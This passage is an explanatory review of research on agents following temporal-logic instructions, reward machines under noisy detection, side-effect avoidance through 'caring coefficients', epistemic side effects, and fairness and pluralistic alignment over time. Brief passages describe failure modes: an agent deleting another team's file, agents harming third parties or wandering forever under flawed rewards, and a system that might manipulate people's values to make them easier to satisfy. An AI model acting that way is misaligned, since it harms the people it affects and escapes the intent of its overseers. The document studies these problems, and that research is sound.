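All these methods need a new machine for each new task, and usually more training. Vaezipoor and colleagues wanted a single agent that could carry out formulas it had never seen. They used a procedure called progression, which rewrites the formula after each step so that only the unfinished part remains. When the agent reaches red, ◇(R ∧ ◇G) becomes ◇G, and when it then reaches green, ◇G becomes "true". The agent earns 1 if the formula becomes true and −1 if it becomes false, and either result ends the episode. The remaining formula serves the same purpose as the machine state. They prove that a policy that sees only the current state and the remaining formula can do as well as one that remembers the whole episode.

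A neural network reads the formula as a tree of operators and events. Because the rules of LTL are the same in every environment, the researchers could train this network in advance on a game with no environment, in which it makes one event true per step and tries to satisfy the formula quickly.

Earlier systems often broke an instruction into subtasks and gave the agent one at a time, which can leave the agent unable to finish. Suppose one room has a blue and a red square, another has a blue and a green square, and each door locks behind the agent. An agent told only "go to blue" has no reason to prefer either room, and it completed half of the tasks in the researchers' test. An agent that sees the full instruction, "blue, then green", can choose the right room.

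The main tests used a 7×7 grid with twelve letters, each in two places. One family of tasks, with more than 5 × 10³⁹ possible instructions, asked for letters in partly fixed orders. The other also named letters to avoid, which changed as the agent made progress. After training, the researchers tried instructions with longer sequences, and others with more sequences to complete in parallel. These are the average rewards on the avoidance tasks:

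| Agent | Tasks as in training | Sequences up to 6 long (3 in training) | 3 parallel sequences (2 in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression, pretrained tree network | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| One subtask at a time | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Whole formula, no progression | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 |

On the tasks without letters to avoid, the first agent scored at least 0.98 even with sequences three times as long as those in training. The subtask agent scored nearly as high but took longer routes.

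The 0.64 is the average score on the tasks with safety rules. A completed task counts 1, a broken rule −1 and running out of time 0, so the agent failed to complete at least 18% of these tasks. The formula specifies exactly what the agent must avoid, but nothing guarantees that the trained network will avoid it. The agent can handle new combinations of the events it trained with, but new events need a different encoding, which the researchers tried only in preliminary experiments.

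### When the detectors are wrong

Progression, like reward machines, assumes that the labelling function detects every event correctly. This is easy to arrange in a simulator. A robot with a camera will miss some events and detect others that didn't happen, and it often can't see what would show whether an event happened.

The group first addressed problems in which the agent can observe only part of its environment. In *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues describe a method for learning a reward machine from experience and using it as the agent's memory. The same six researchers give the details in a longer version, *Learning Reward Machines* (2021), which a journal published in 2023. In their example, pressing a button makes a cookie appear at random in one of two rooms. The agent sees only the room it is in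 and gets a reward of 1 for each cookie it eats.

A machine with a single state can predict these rewards perfectly by outputting 1 when the agent eats a cookie, but it has no memory. The researchers therefore search for the machine that best predicts the agent's next observation. An ideal one has four states: no cookie, a cookie in one of the rooms, a cookie in the green room, and a cookie in the blue room. If the agent finds the blue room empty, the machine moves to the "green room" state, and the agent knows where to go. The search is a discrete optimisation problem over recorded episodes, and simple local search with restarts solved it better than the exact methods they tried. The resulting agents clearly outperformed three standard deep RL methods in three environments. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which published the first version, was mainly concerned about whether the optimisation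 would scale.

This removes the need to write the machine, but a person still has to supply the detectors, and these must correctly interpret what the agent sees. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) dropped the assumption that the detectors are accurate in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*. In their example, a mining robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. It has only an estimated probability of gold for each cell.

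The simplest approach is to treat the detector's best guess as fact. For example, one cell holds pyrite, but the robot gives it a 0.6 chance of holding gold. After digging there, the robot counts the gold as collected and heads to the depot with worthless pyrite.

Keeping a probability for each machine state and updating it after every step can still give wrong estimates, because the usual update treats each detection as independent evidence. If the robot digs in a cell with a 0.3 chance of gold, the probability that it has gold is 0.3. After a second dig there, the update gives 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, and after ten digs it gives 0.97. The true probability is still 0.3, because either every dig in that cell yields gold or none does. In the experiments, the robot did dig in the same cell repeatedly.

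Li and colleagues propose temporal dependency modelling, which trains a network to estimate the machine state directly from the whole history, so that the network can learn which detections depend on one another. They prove that when the agent can't observe everything, this method can always give the right probabilities, while the two simpler methods can't always do so, even with an ideal detector.

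They tested the methods in three larger simulations, over eight runs each. In one, a car has to fetch a package without running a red light, and its only camera faces forward. When the car treated its best guesses as fact, it often reversed through the junction on red, since it never saw the light. In another, a robot must leave a kitchen clean but can't see the kitchen's condition from the foyer. A robot using independent updates often stayed in the foyer while its estimated probability that the chores were done kept rising. In every environment, an agent using temporal dependency modelling learned about as fast and performed about as well as one with perfect detectors. A recurrent network without the reward machine made little progress.

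The method needs a lot of labelled data. For each of these simulations, the researchers recorded 2,000 episodes with the true machine state marked at every step, and the agent also needs correct rewards during training. Each new task needs a new network. Li and colleagues warn that some transitions may be too rare to learn, and accidents could well be among them. The simpler methods can use a general-purpose model. GPT-4o, given images of the traffic simulation and no special training, detected events nearly as well as a custom network, although the researchers tested this only on recorded episodes.

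Other groups have since tried to reduce these problems. Creus Castanyer and colleagues had GPT-4o write detectors as code, which work only where a program can read the simulator's state. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) learn the machine itself from unreliable detections. Their program samples several versions of what might have happened in each episode and looks for a small machine that fits most of them. It searches again if the machine mispredicts how episodes end too often. With one or two unreliable sensors at 80% confidence, it matched a handwritten machine on coffee delivery and on coffee and mail together, but it did worse on a task with four places to visit in order. A method that ignores noise degraded badly. The new method still updates its probabilities as if detections were independent, so it has the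 same weakness as the robot that kept digging. It also requires that each episode's success or failure be known with certainty.

The RM-VLM system of Parac, Ardon and colleagues corrects for the known error rates of its vision-language model, which the researchers estimate from a small labelled sample. It also uses facts about the environment, such as that a locked drawer can't be open, to discount impossible detections. On a simulated robot arm told to open a drawer and a window, the system had a success rate of 0.98, compared with 0.59 using best guesses and 0.49 using independent updates. When the robot had to close both and then lock them, the success rate was 0.53, compared with 0.97 using perfect labels. The vision-language model was least reliable at recognising that a drawer or window was closed.

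### Who writes the specification

Someone also has to write the formula or the machine, and few people who might want to instruct a robot can write LTL. Creus Castanyer and colleagues have one language model draft the machine and a second criticise it over several rounds. A person can then approve or correct the result. In three difficult grid tasks with keys and locked doors, an agent with one of these machines earned close to the maximum reward. The same algorithm without the machine learned nothing, even with a bonus for curiosity, and a language model that chose the actions itself also learned nothing. The agent also reads a short description of its current stage, such as "pick up a blue key", which allowed an agent trained on two tasks to complete a third, made up of familiar stages, without further training.

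To see how often the drafts were correct, the researchers had open models of different sizes write machines for 1,000 tasks. The larger models were considerably more reliable. But another language model judged the drafts, and it might miss the same mistakes as the models it was judging.

Parac, Ardon and colleagues compared drafts with machines written by experts, which is a stricter test. Over ten attempts at each of twelve tasks, their language model produced an equivalent machine 114 times out of 120. Given the experts' list of events, it succeeded every time. The six failures were all malformed machines. This is the better kind of failure because a program can automatically reject a malformed machine but can't tell when a valid one describes the wrong task. The agents in their main experiments trained on the experts' machines, so the success rates for the robot arm measure how well detection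 works, not the effect of a bad draft.

The twelve instructions were also short and fairly unambiguous, such as "Place the cube into the drawer", so it is unclear how well the model would handle vaguer ones. Even a perfect translation leaves out whatever the instruction doesn't mention.

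## Agents that consider how their actions affect others

A designer can't list everything an agent should leave alone, but most of those things would be on the list because somebody wants them. *Be Considerate*, by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, therefore bases part of the agent's reward on how well others can do after it has finished. This gives the agent a reason to avoid breaking a vase if the next person in the room wants to put flowers in it. The designer doesn't have to mention the vase, but must supply an estimate of what other people want.

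### Whose abilities count

The paper starts from a remark by Amodei and co-authors: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." Whether a side effect is bad depends on whom it harms, and the same change can help one person and hurt another. The version published at the AAMAS conference in 2022 counts a side effect as negative if it impedes the future wellbeing or agency of others, where agency means roughly what they are still able to do.

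Earlier methods judge a change by how it affects the agent itself. *Relative reachability*, which Victoria Krakovna and co-authors proposed in 2019, penalises the agent for making other states harder for itself to reach. *Attainable utility preservation*, by Alexander Turner and co-authors, penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other reward functions, which can be random. Either method can protect the vase, because an agent that breaks it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole.

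Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, instead give the agent a bonus for the tasks it could still do afterwards. Each task is to reach a goal state, and a goal N steps away is worth γᴺ. With γ = 0.9, a goal ten steps away is worth 0.35 and an impossible one 0. On its own, this bonus gives the agent an incentive to take food away from a person who is eating, because eating the food makes every future task involving it impossible. The researchers prevent this by comparing the outcome with a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. If a task would have become impossible anyway, the agent gains nothing by keeping it possible.

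The baseline, in which the agent does nothing, has to start at the right moment. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The two older methods usually restart the baseline at every step. Once the door is open, doing nothing also ends with a broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues run the baseline from the beginning, when the door was shut, which gives the agent a reason to close it.

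None of these methods needs information about other people, which is an advantage. But the agent's own abilities are a poor guide to how its actions affect people whose abilities differ. For example, a tall robot that leaves the salt on the top shelf can still reach it, but a shorter person may not be able to.

### Adding other people's returns to the reward

In the basic set-up of *Be Considerate*, one agent learns, and the others act only after it has finished, following fixed policies. The designer supplies a set of possible value functions for the others and a probability P(V) for each. These can stand for several people or for several guesses about one person. The modified reward is:

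- on every step before the last: α₁ × r
- on the last step: α₁ × r + γ × α₂ × (sum of P(V) × V(final state) over all V)

Here r is the agent's own reward, and α₁ and α₂ are the caring coefficients. Setting α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 gives the original reward, while setting α₁ = 0 makes the agent ignore its own reward. When γ = 1, the simplest future-task bonus is a special case of this formula in which every value function is the agent's own.

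Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also give several variants:

- *worst case*: use the lowest value that any possible value function gives the final state, which guards against rare disasters;
- *no credit for improvements*: replace V(final state) with the lower of V(final state) and V(initial state), so the agent loses reward for leaving others worse off but gains none for leaving them better off;
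- *separate coefficients*: give each agent its own α;
- *worst-off agent*: use the lowest of the agents' expected returns, each multiplied by its coefficient.

Three of these rewards lead to different behaviour in a grid with six agents and one doll. The learning agent plays with the doll and may then leave it for the others. With the basic reward, it leaves the doll close to most of them. With the worst-case variant, it minimises the doll's distance from the farthest agent. When the reward gives no credit for improvements, it leaves the doll where it found it, because any move would harm agent 6. An agent that considers only its own future tasks leaves the doll at its own door.

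Under the no-credit variant, an agent can still do damage and then just enough good to make up for it. Comparing with the initial state also fails to separate harm the agent causes from harm that would have happened anyway, a distinction Krakovna's baseline policy is meant to make. The worst-off formula is flawed because, if returns are positive, a larger coefficient makes an agent look better off, so its welfare is less likely to be the one that counts. The published version keeps the idea but omits the formula.

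Another version rewards the agent for what others can still do. Five colleagues need a key to collect parcels, and the learning agent can leave it in one of three places. Two colleagues can enter Room 1, four can enter Room 2, and all five can enter the common area, which is farthest away. With α₂ = 5, these places are worth 2, 4 and 5 points, and the agent chooses Room 2 because one more point doesn't outweigh the longer walk. With α₂ = 25, it leaves the key in the common area.

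### How much caring is enough

The preprint contains a small experiment with a shared key. Two agents in a grid must each fetch wood and a hammer, make a box in a locked factory, and leave. Both act at the same time, so the first agent's reward includes a share of the second's at every step instead of an estimate at the end. With α₁ = 1, the first agent learned three policies, depending on α₂:

| First agent's policy | Own return | Second agent's return | Total |
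|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The agent maximises its own return plus α₂ times the other's. Leaving with the key is best as long as

−24 − 123α₂ > −25 − 33α₂, which means α₂ < 1/90.

Returning the key afterwards is better than waiting as long as

−25 − 33α₂ > −33 − 25α₂, which means α₂ < 1.

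An agent will return the key even if it gives the other agent's losses only slightly more than 1/90 of the weight of its own, because giving up one point saves the other agent 90. If it weighs the other agent's losses more than its own, it will give up 8 points to save the other agent 8, which gains the pair nothing overall.

With both coefficients at 1 and no discounting, the modified return is the sum of the two agents' returns, so a policy that maximizes it also maximizes the total. Raising α₂ further can leave the total unchanged or reduce it. In another experiment, the second agent starts after the first has left. At high values of α₂, the first agent loses 12 points by carrying extra wood to the factory for its successor, and this lowers the average return of the two.

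An agent that cares strongly about one party can also make things worse for a third. Suppose three agents want to reach an exit, each step carries a penalty of 1, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 when someone walks through it. The learning agent gives itself and the third agent a coefficient of 1. It walks through the garden if the owner's coefficient is 0 and goes round if that coefficient is 1. If the coefficient is 10, the agent takes a penalty of 50 to build a fence, which forces the third agent to go round too. The fence saves the owner 20, but the penalty of 50 and the third agent's extra steps leave the group more than 30 worse off. The agent still builds it because it counts the owner's loss of 20 as 200.

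### What the published version changed

The AAMAS paper drops the key experiment with simultaneous agents and adds four tests in a kitchen, where a robot cooks and then someone else does. In the table, the first number is how many extra steps the robot takes, and the second is how many the next cook takes. Both are relative to starting in an untouched kitchen and considering nobody else. An infinity sign means the next cook can't finish.

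| Kitchen | Ordinary reward | Robot's own future tasks | Next cook's value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad: food spoils if the fridge stays open | 0, ∞ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut: the next cook has an allergy | 0, ∞ | 1, ∞ | 2, 0 |
| Salt: the next cook is shorter | 0, ∞ | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies: the next cook needs a hot oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the peanut kitchen, a robot that considers only its own future tasks wipes the surfaces but doesn't disinfect them, because wiping is enough for its own needs. The comparison somewhat favors the new method. The competing method in the middle column lacks Krakovna's baseline policy, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues gave the robot the next cook's exact value function. The test therefore shows how useful correct information about other people is, but it doesn't show whether a robot could obtain that information.

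The published version is also narrower. The preprint counted climate and waterways among the things an agent might affect, while the published version concentrates on humans. Both versions assume that people wait for a robot to finish before they act. The preprint listed as a limitation that people don't usually do this, but the published version does not. A household robot that works while the residents are out comes reasonably close to meeting the assumption.

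### Where the approach can fail

The authors don't explain how to obtain a realistic set of value functions. They mention observation, simulation and crowdsourcing in the preprint, and warn in the published version that inaccurate estimates could lead to behaviour that is "actually harmful". Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, had tried to avoid needing supplied estimates. Their agent uses its own value function to evaluate the other agent's situation, as if the two had swapped places. In a grid where a robot and a cat could injure each other, less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, but they also learned more slowly to survive, because harming the cat removes the only danger. The method assumes that the two agents have similar preferences, so it would presumably miss the allergy in the peanut kitchen.

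A language-model agent can lack this information too. In Faisal's example, the agent that deleted another team's file would have needed to ask that team how much the file mattered to them, or already have some idea.

Comparing different agents' rewards is harder still. Multiplying all the second agent's rewards in the key experiment by ten leaves its best policy unchanged, so nobody could detect the change by watching it. But the switching points fall to 1/900 and 1/10, so a first agent with α₂ = 0.5 now waits for the key when it would previously have gone first. Observing the agents is therefore not enough to determine what the coefficient should be.

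The modified reward can also give an agent a reason never to finish, because it includes the effect on others only at the end. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that an optimal policy always finishes if γ = 1, every step has a negative reward, and some policy is certain to finish from every state. Under these conditions, an agent that might go on forever has an expected return of minus infinity. This argument fails with discounting. If γ = 0.9 and each step has a reward of −1, wandering forever has a return of only −10. If every possible ending has a value of −20 to the others and both coefficients are 1, finishing on the next step has a return of −1 + 0.9 × (−20), or −19, so the optimal policy is to wander forever.

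Finally, α₂ can also be negative. At α₂ = −1, leaving with the key scores −24 + 123 = 99, while returning the key scores 8. McIlraith and her coauthors acknowledge that someone could use a negative coefficient to harm others.

### Effects on what people know

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines its title term as changes in what others know or believe that an agent's objective doesn't specify. A robot can tidy a kitchen, for example, and still cause trouble if nobody knows where it has put things. The side effect may be a false belief, a loss of knowledge, or even a true belief. In one example, Bob avoids a mall during a pandemic because he thinks it is closed. His virtual assistant correctly tells him it is open, so he goes and gets infected.

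A person who can't see into a closed cupboard acts on what they have seen before, so the same kitchen can be worth different amounts to people who have seen different things. The researchers represent this with a value function V(h, s), where h is what the person has observed and s is the actual state.

In their main test, a robot takes utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, cooks, and puts everything away. Putting everything in the corner cupboard is quickest, but a person looking for dishes then needs 7 extra steps, or never finds them if they check only one cupboard. A robot that assumes the person can see everything puts it all in the other cupboard, so someone looking for utensils needs 1 extra step. With the history-based reward, the robot takes 4 extra steps to put each item back where the person expects it.

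This result depends on the coefficient α₂. The robot assigns equal probability to the person wanting dishes or utensils, so the quickest arrangement makes the person take 3.5 steps on average, fewer than the 4 the robot takes. The robot puts each item back because the researchers set α₂ to 4.01, and it wouldn't if α₂ were 1. In two other cases, the robot's penalty is much smaller than the one the person avoids. The robot incurs a penalty of 2 for walking around a "Wet Floor" sign instead of knocking it over, which prevents a fall with a penalty of 10 for the person. It incurs a penalty of 1 for closing a cupboard, which keeps the person from finding and eating expired food, with a penalty of 8.

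The robot has no reason to avoid causing false beliefs that don't harm the person, although many people would object to those too. Klassen and colleagues also wrote the human policies by hand. They call for explicit and more realistic models of belief, and suggest a sufficiently advanced language model might be able to predict what people would believe.

McIlraith's 2025 AI2050 fellowship continues in this direction. AI2050 describes its goal as "Purposeful Theory of Mind", in which a system would attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to itself and others, and would have an incentive to pursue its objectives with their welfare and agency in mind. Attributing beliefs could supply some of what the researchers wrote by hand for the kitchen, and caring coefficients already provide a simple form of the incentive.

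### Fairness that depends on the past

When an agent repeatedly affects several people, how it should treat them next may depend on what each has already received. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023; published at ICML in 2024) compares two ways to send 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then 20,000 a month to country B for the next two. The other sends 10,000 a month to each. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses under either plan, but under the first, B has none for the first two months.

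Their framework has three parts: a function that measures how well each person has done so far, a filter that picks when to check, and a function that combines the results into one score. The check can happen just once, at the end, or it can happen at regular intervals, at every step, or after some event, such as the delivery of each million doses.

Suppose two customers, A and B, receive four doughnuts one at a time. After each doughnut, the score is log(A's total + 1) + log(B's total + 1), which for a given number of doughnuts is highest when the totals are equal. The orders AABB and ABAB both end with a score of log 9, or 2.20, but the scores over all four steps add up to 5.78 for AABB and 6.07 for ABAB. The difference comes entirely from the second step, when the customers have 2 and 0 doughnuts under AABB and 1 each under ABAB.

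To take turns, an agent has to remember who has had what, much as the coffee robot needed a reward machine to remember whether it had the coffee. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough for the fairness measure if and only if the measure has finitely many possible values and a regular expression can describe the histories that lead to each value. As with reward machines, a finite memory can't keep an unlimited count, though in practice episodes end before the count gets too large. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) also deals with fairness over long runs.

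Their algorithm, FairQCM, adapts the counterfactual experiences used with reward machines. After each real step, it also learns from what would have happened if people had previously received different amounts. In the main experiment, a shop bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps, and each of five customers is at the counter 80% of the time. A doughnut given to someone who is absent goes to waste. Over ten runs, FairQCM achieved higher fairness scores than both agents with the same memory but no counterfactual experiences and a recurrent network that had to learn what to remember. The recurrent network was quicker to learn to avoid waste.

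FairQCM also did best in a lending simulation, where the score at each step is minus the difference between the numbers of loans to two groups. All the methods reached the bank's profit target of 10%. But equal numbers of loans may not be good for both groups. Members of one group start with a 0.5 chance of repaying, and members of the other with a 0.9 chance. Repaying raises that chance by 0.1 and defaulting lowers it by 0.1, within limits. After one default, a borrower from the first group has a 0.4 chance of repaying, and another loan changes that chance by an average of 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.6 × 0.1, or −0.02. The fairness score still counts that loan in the group's favour. The authors say they have "only scratched the surface" of possible fairness measures, and that choosing one for practical use requires domain experts.

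### Many people with different values

Two workshop papers from 2024 apply these ideas to pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems reflect many people's values instead of a single set. In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) argue that an agent should pursue its goals in a way that contributes to the welfare of the group and preserves other people's agency, but doesn't have to conform to others' preferences or to social norms. They add no new experiments, but suggest giving larger coefficients to people with lower expected returns, or using a vote to combine the values within a group. They also repeat the fence example, which fits their definition poorly because the fence makes the group worse off overall.

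*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) considers an assistant that books dinners for five friends with different tastes. No single restaurant suits everyone, but a sequence of them can. After every ten dinners, the score counts how many times each friend has had their preferred kind of food, and at the end it multiplies all these counts together. If one friend gets nothing they like in the first ten dinners, the product is zero whatever happens later. The doughnut experiment avoids this by adding 1 to each count.

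People's values also change, and an AI system may help change them. Klassen and colleagues point out that a group with less diverse preferences might be easier to satisfy, which could give a system an incentive to manipulate people. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) cites their paper and raises the similar problem that a test of pluralism that suits one group of evaluators may not suit another. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that agents make pluralistic alignment harder because they do more than answer isolated prompts.

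*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes a way to keep up with changing values without retraining from scratch. A language model generates several possible decisions, a "jury" of reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. As values change, new reward models join later juries. Such a system could follow the five friends' tastes as they change. But if it decided each dinner separately by majority vote, three friends who liked the same food could outvote the other two every time.
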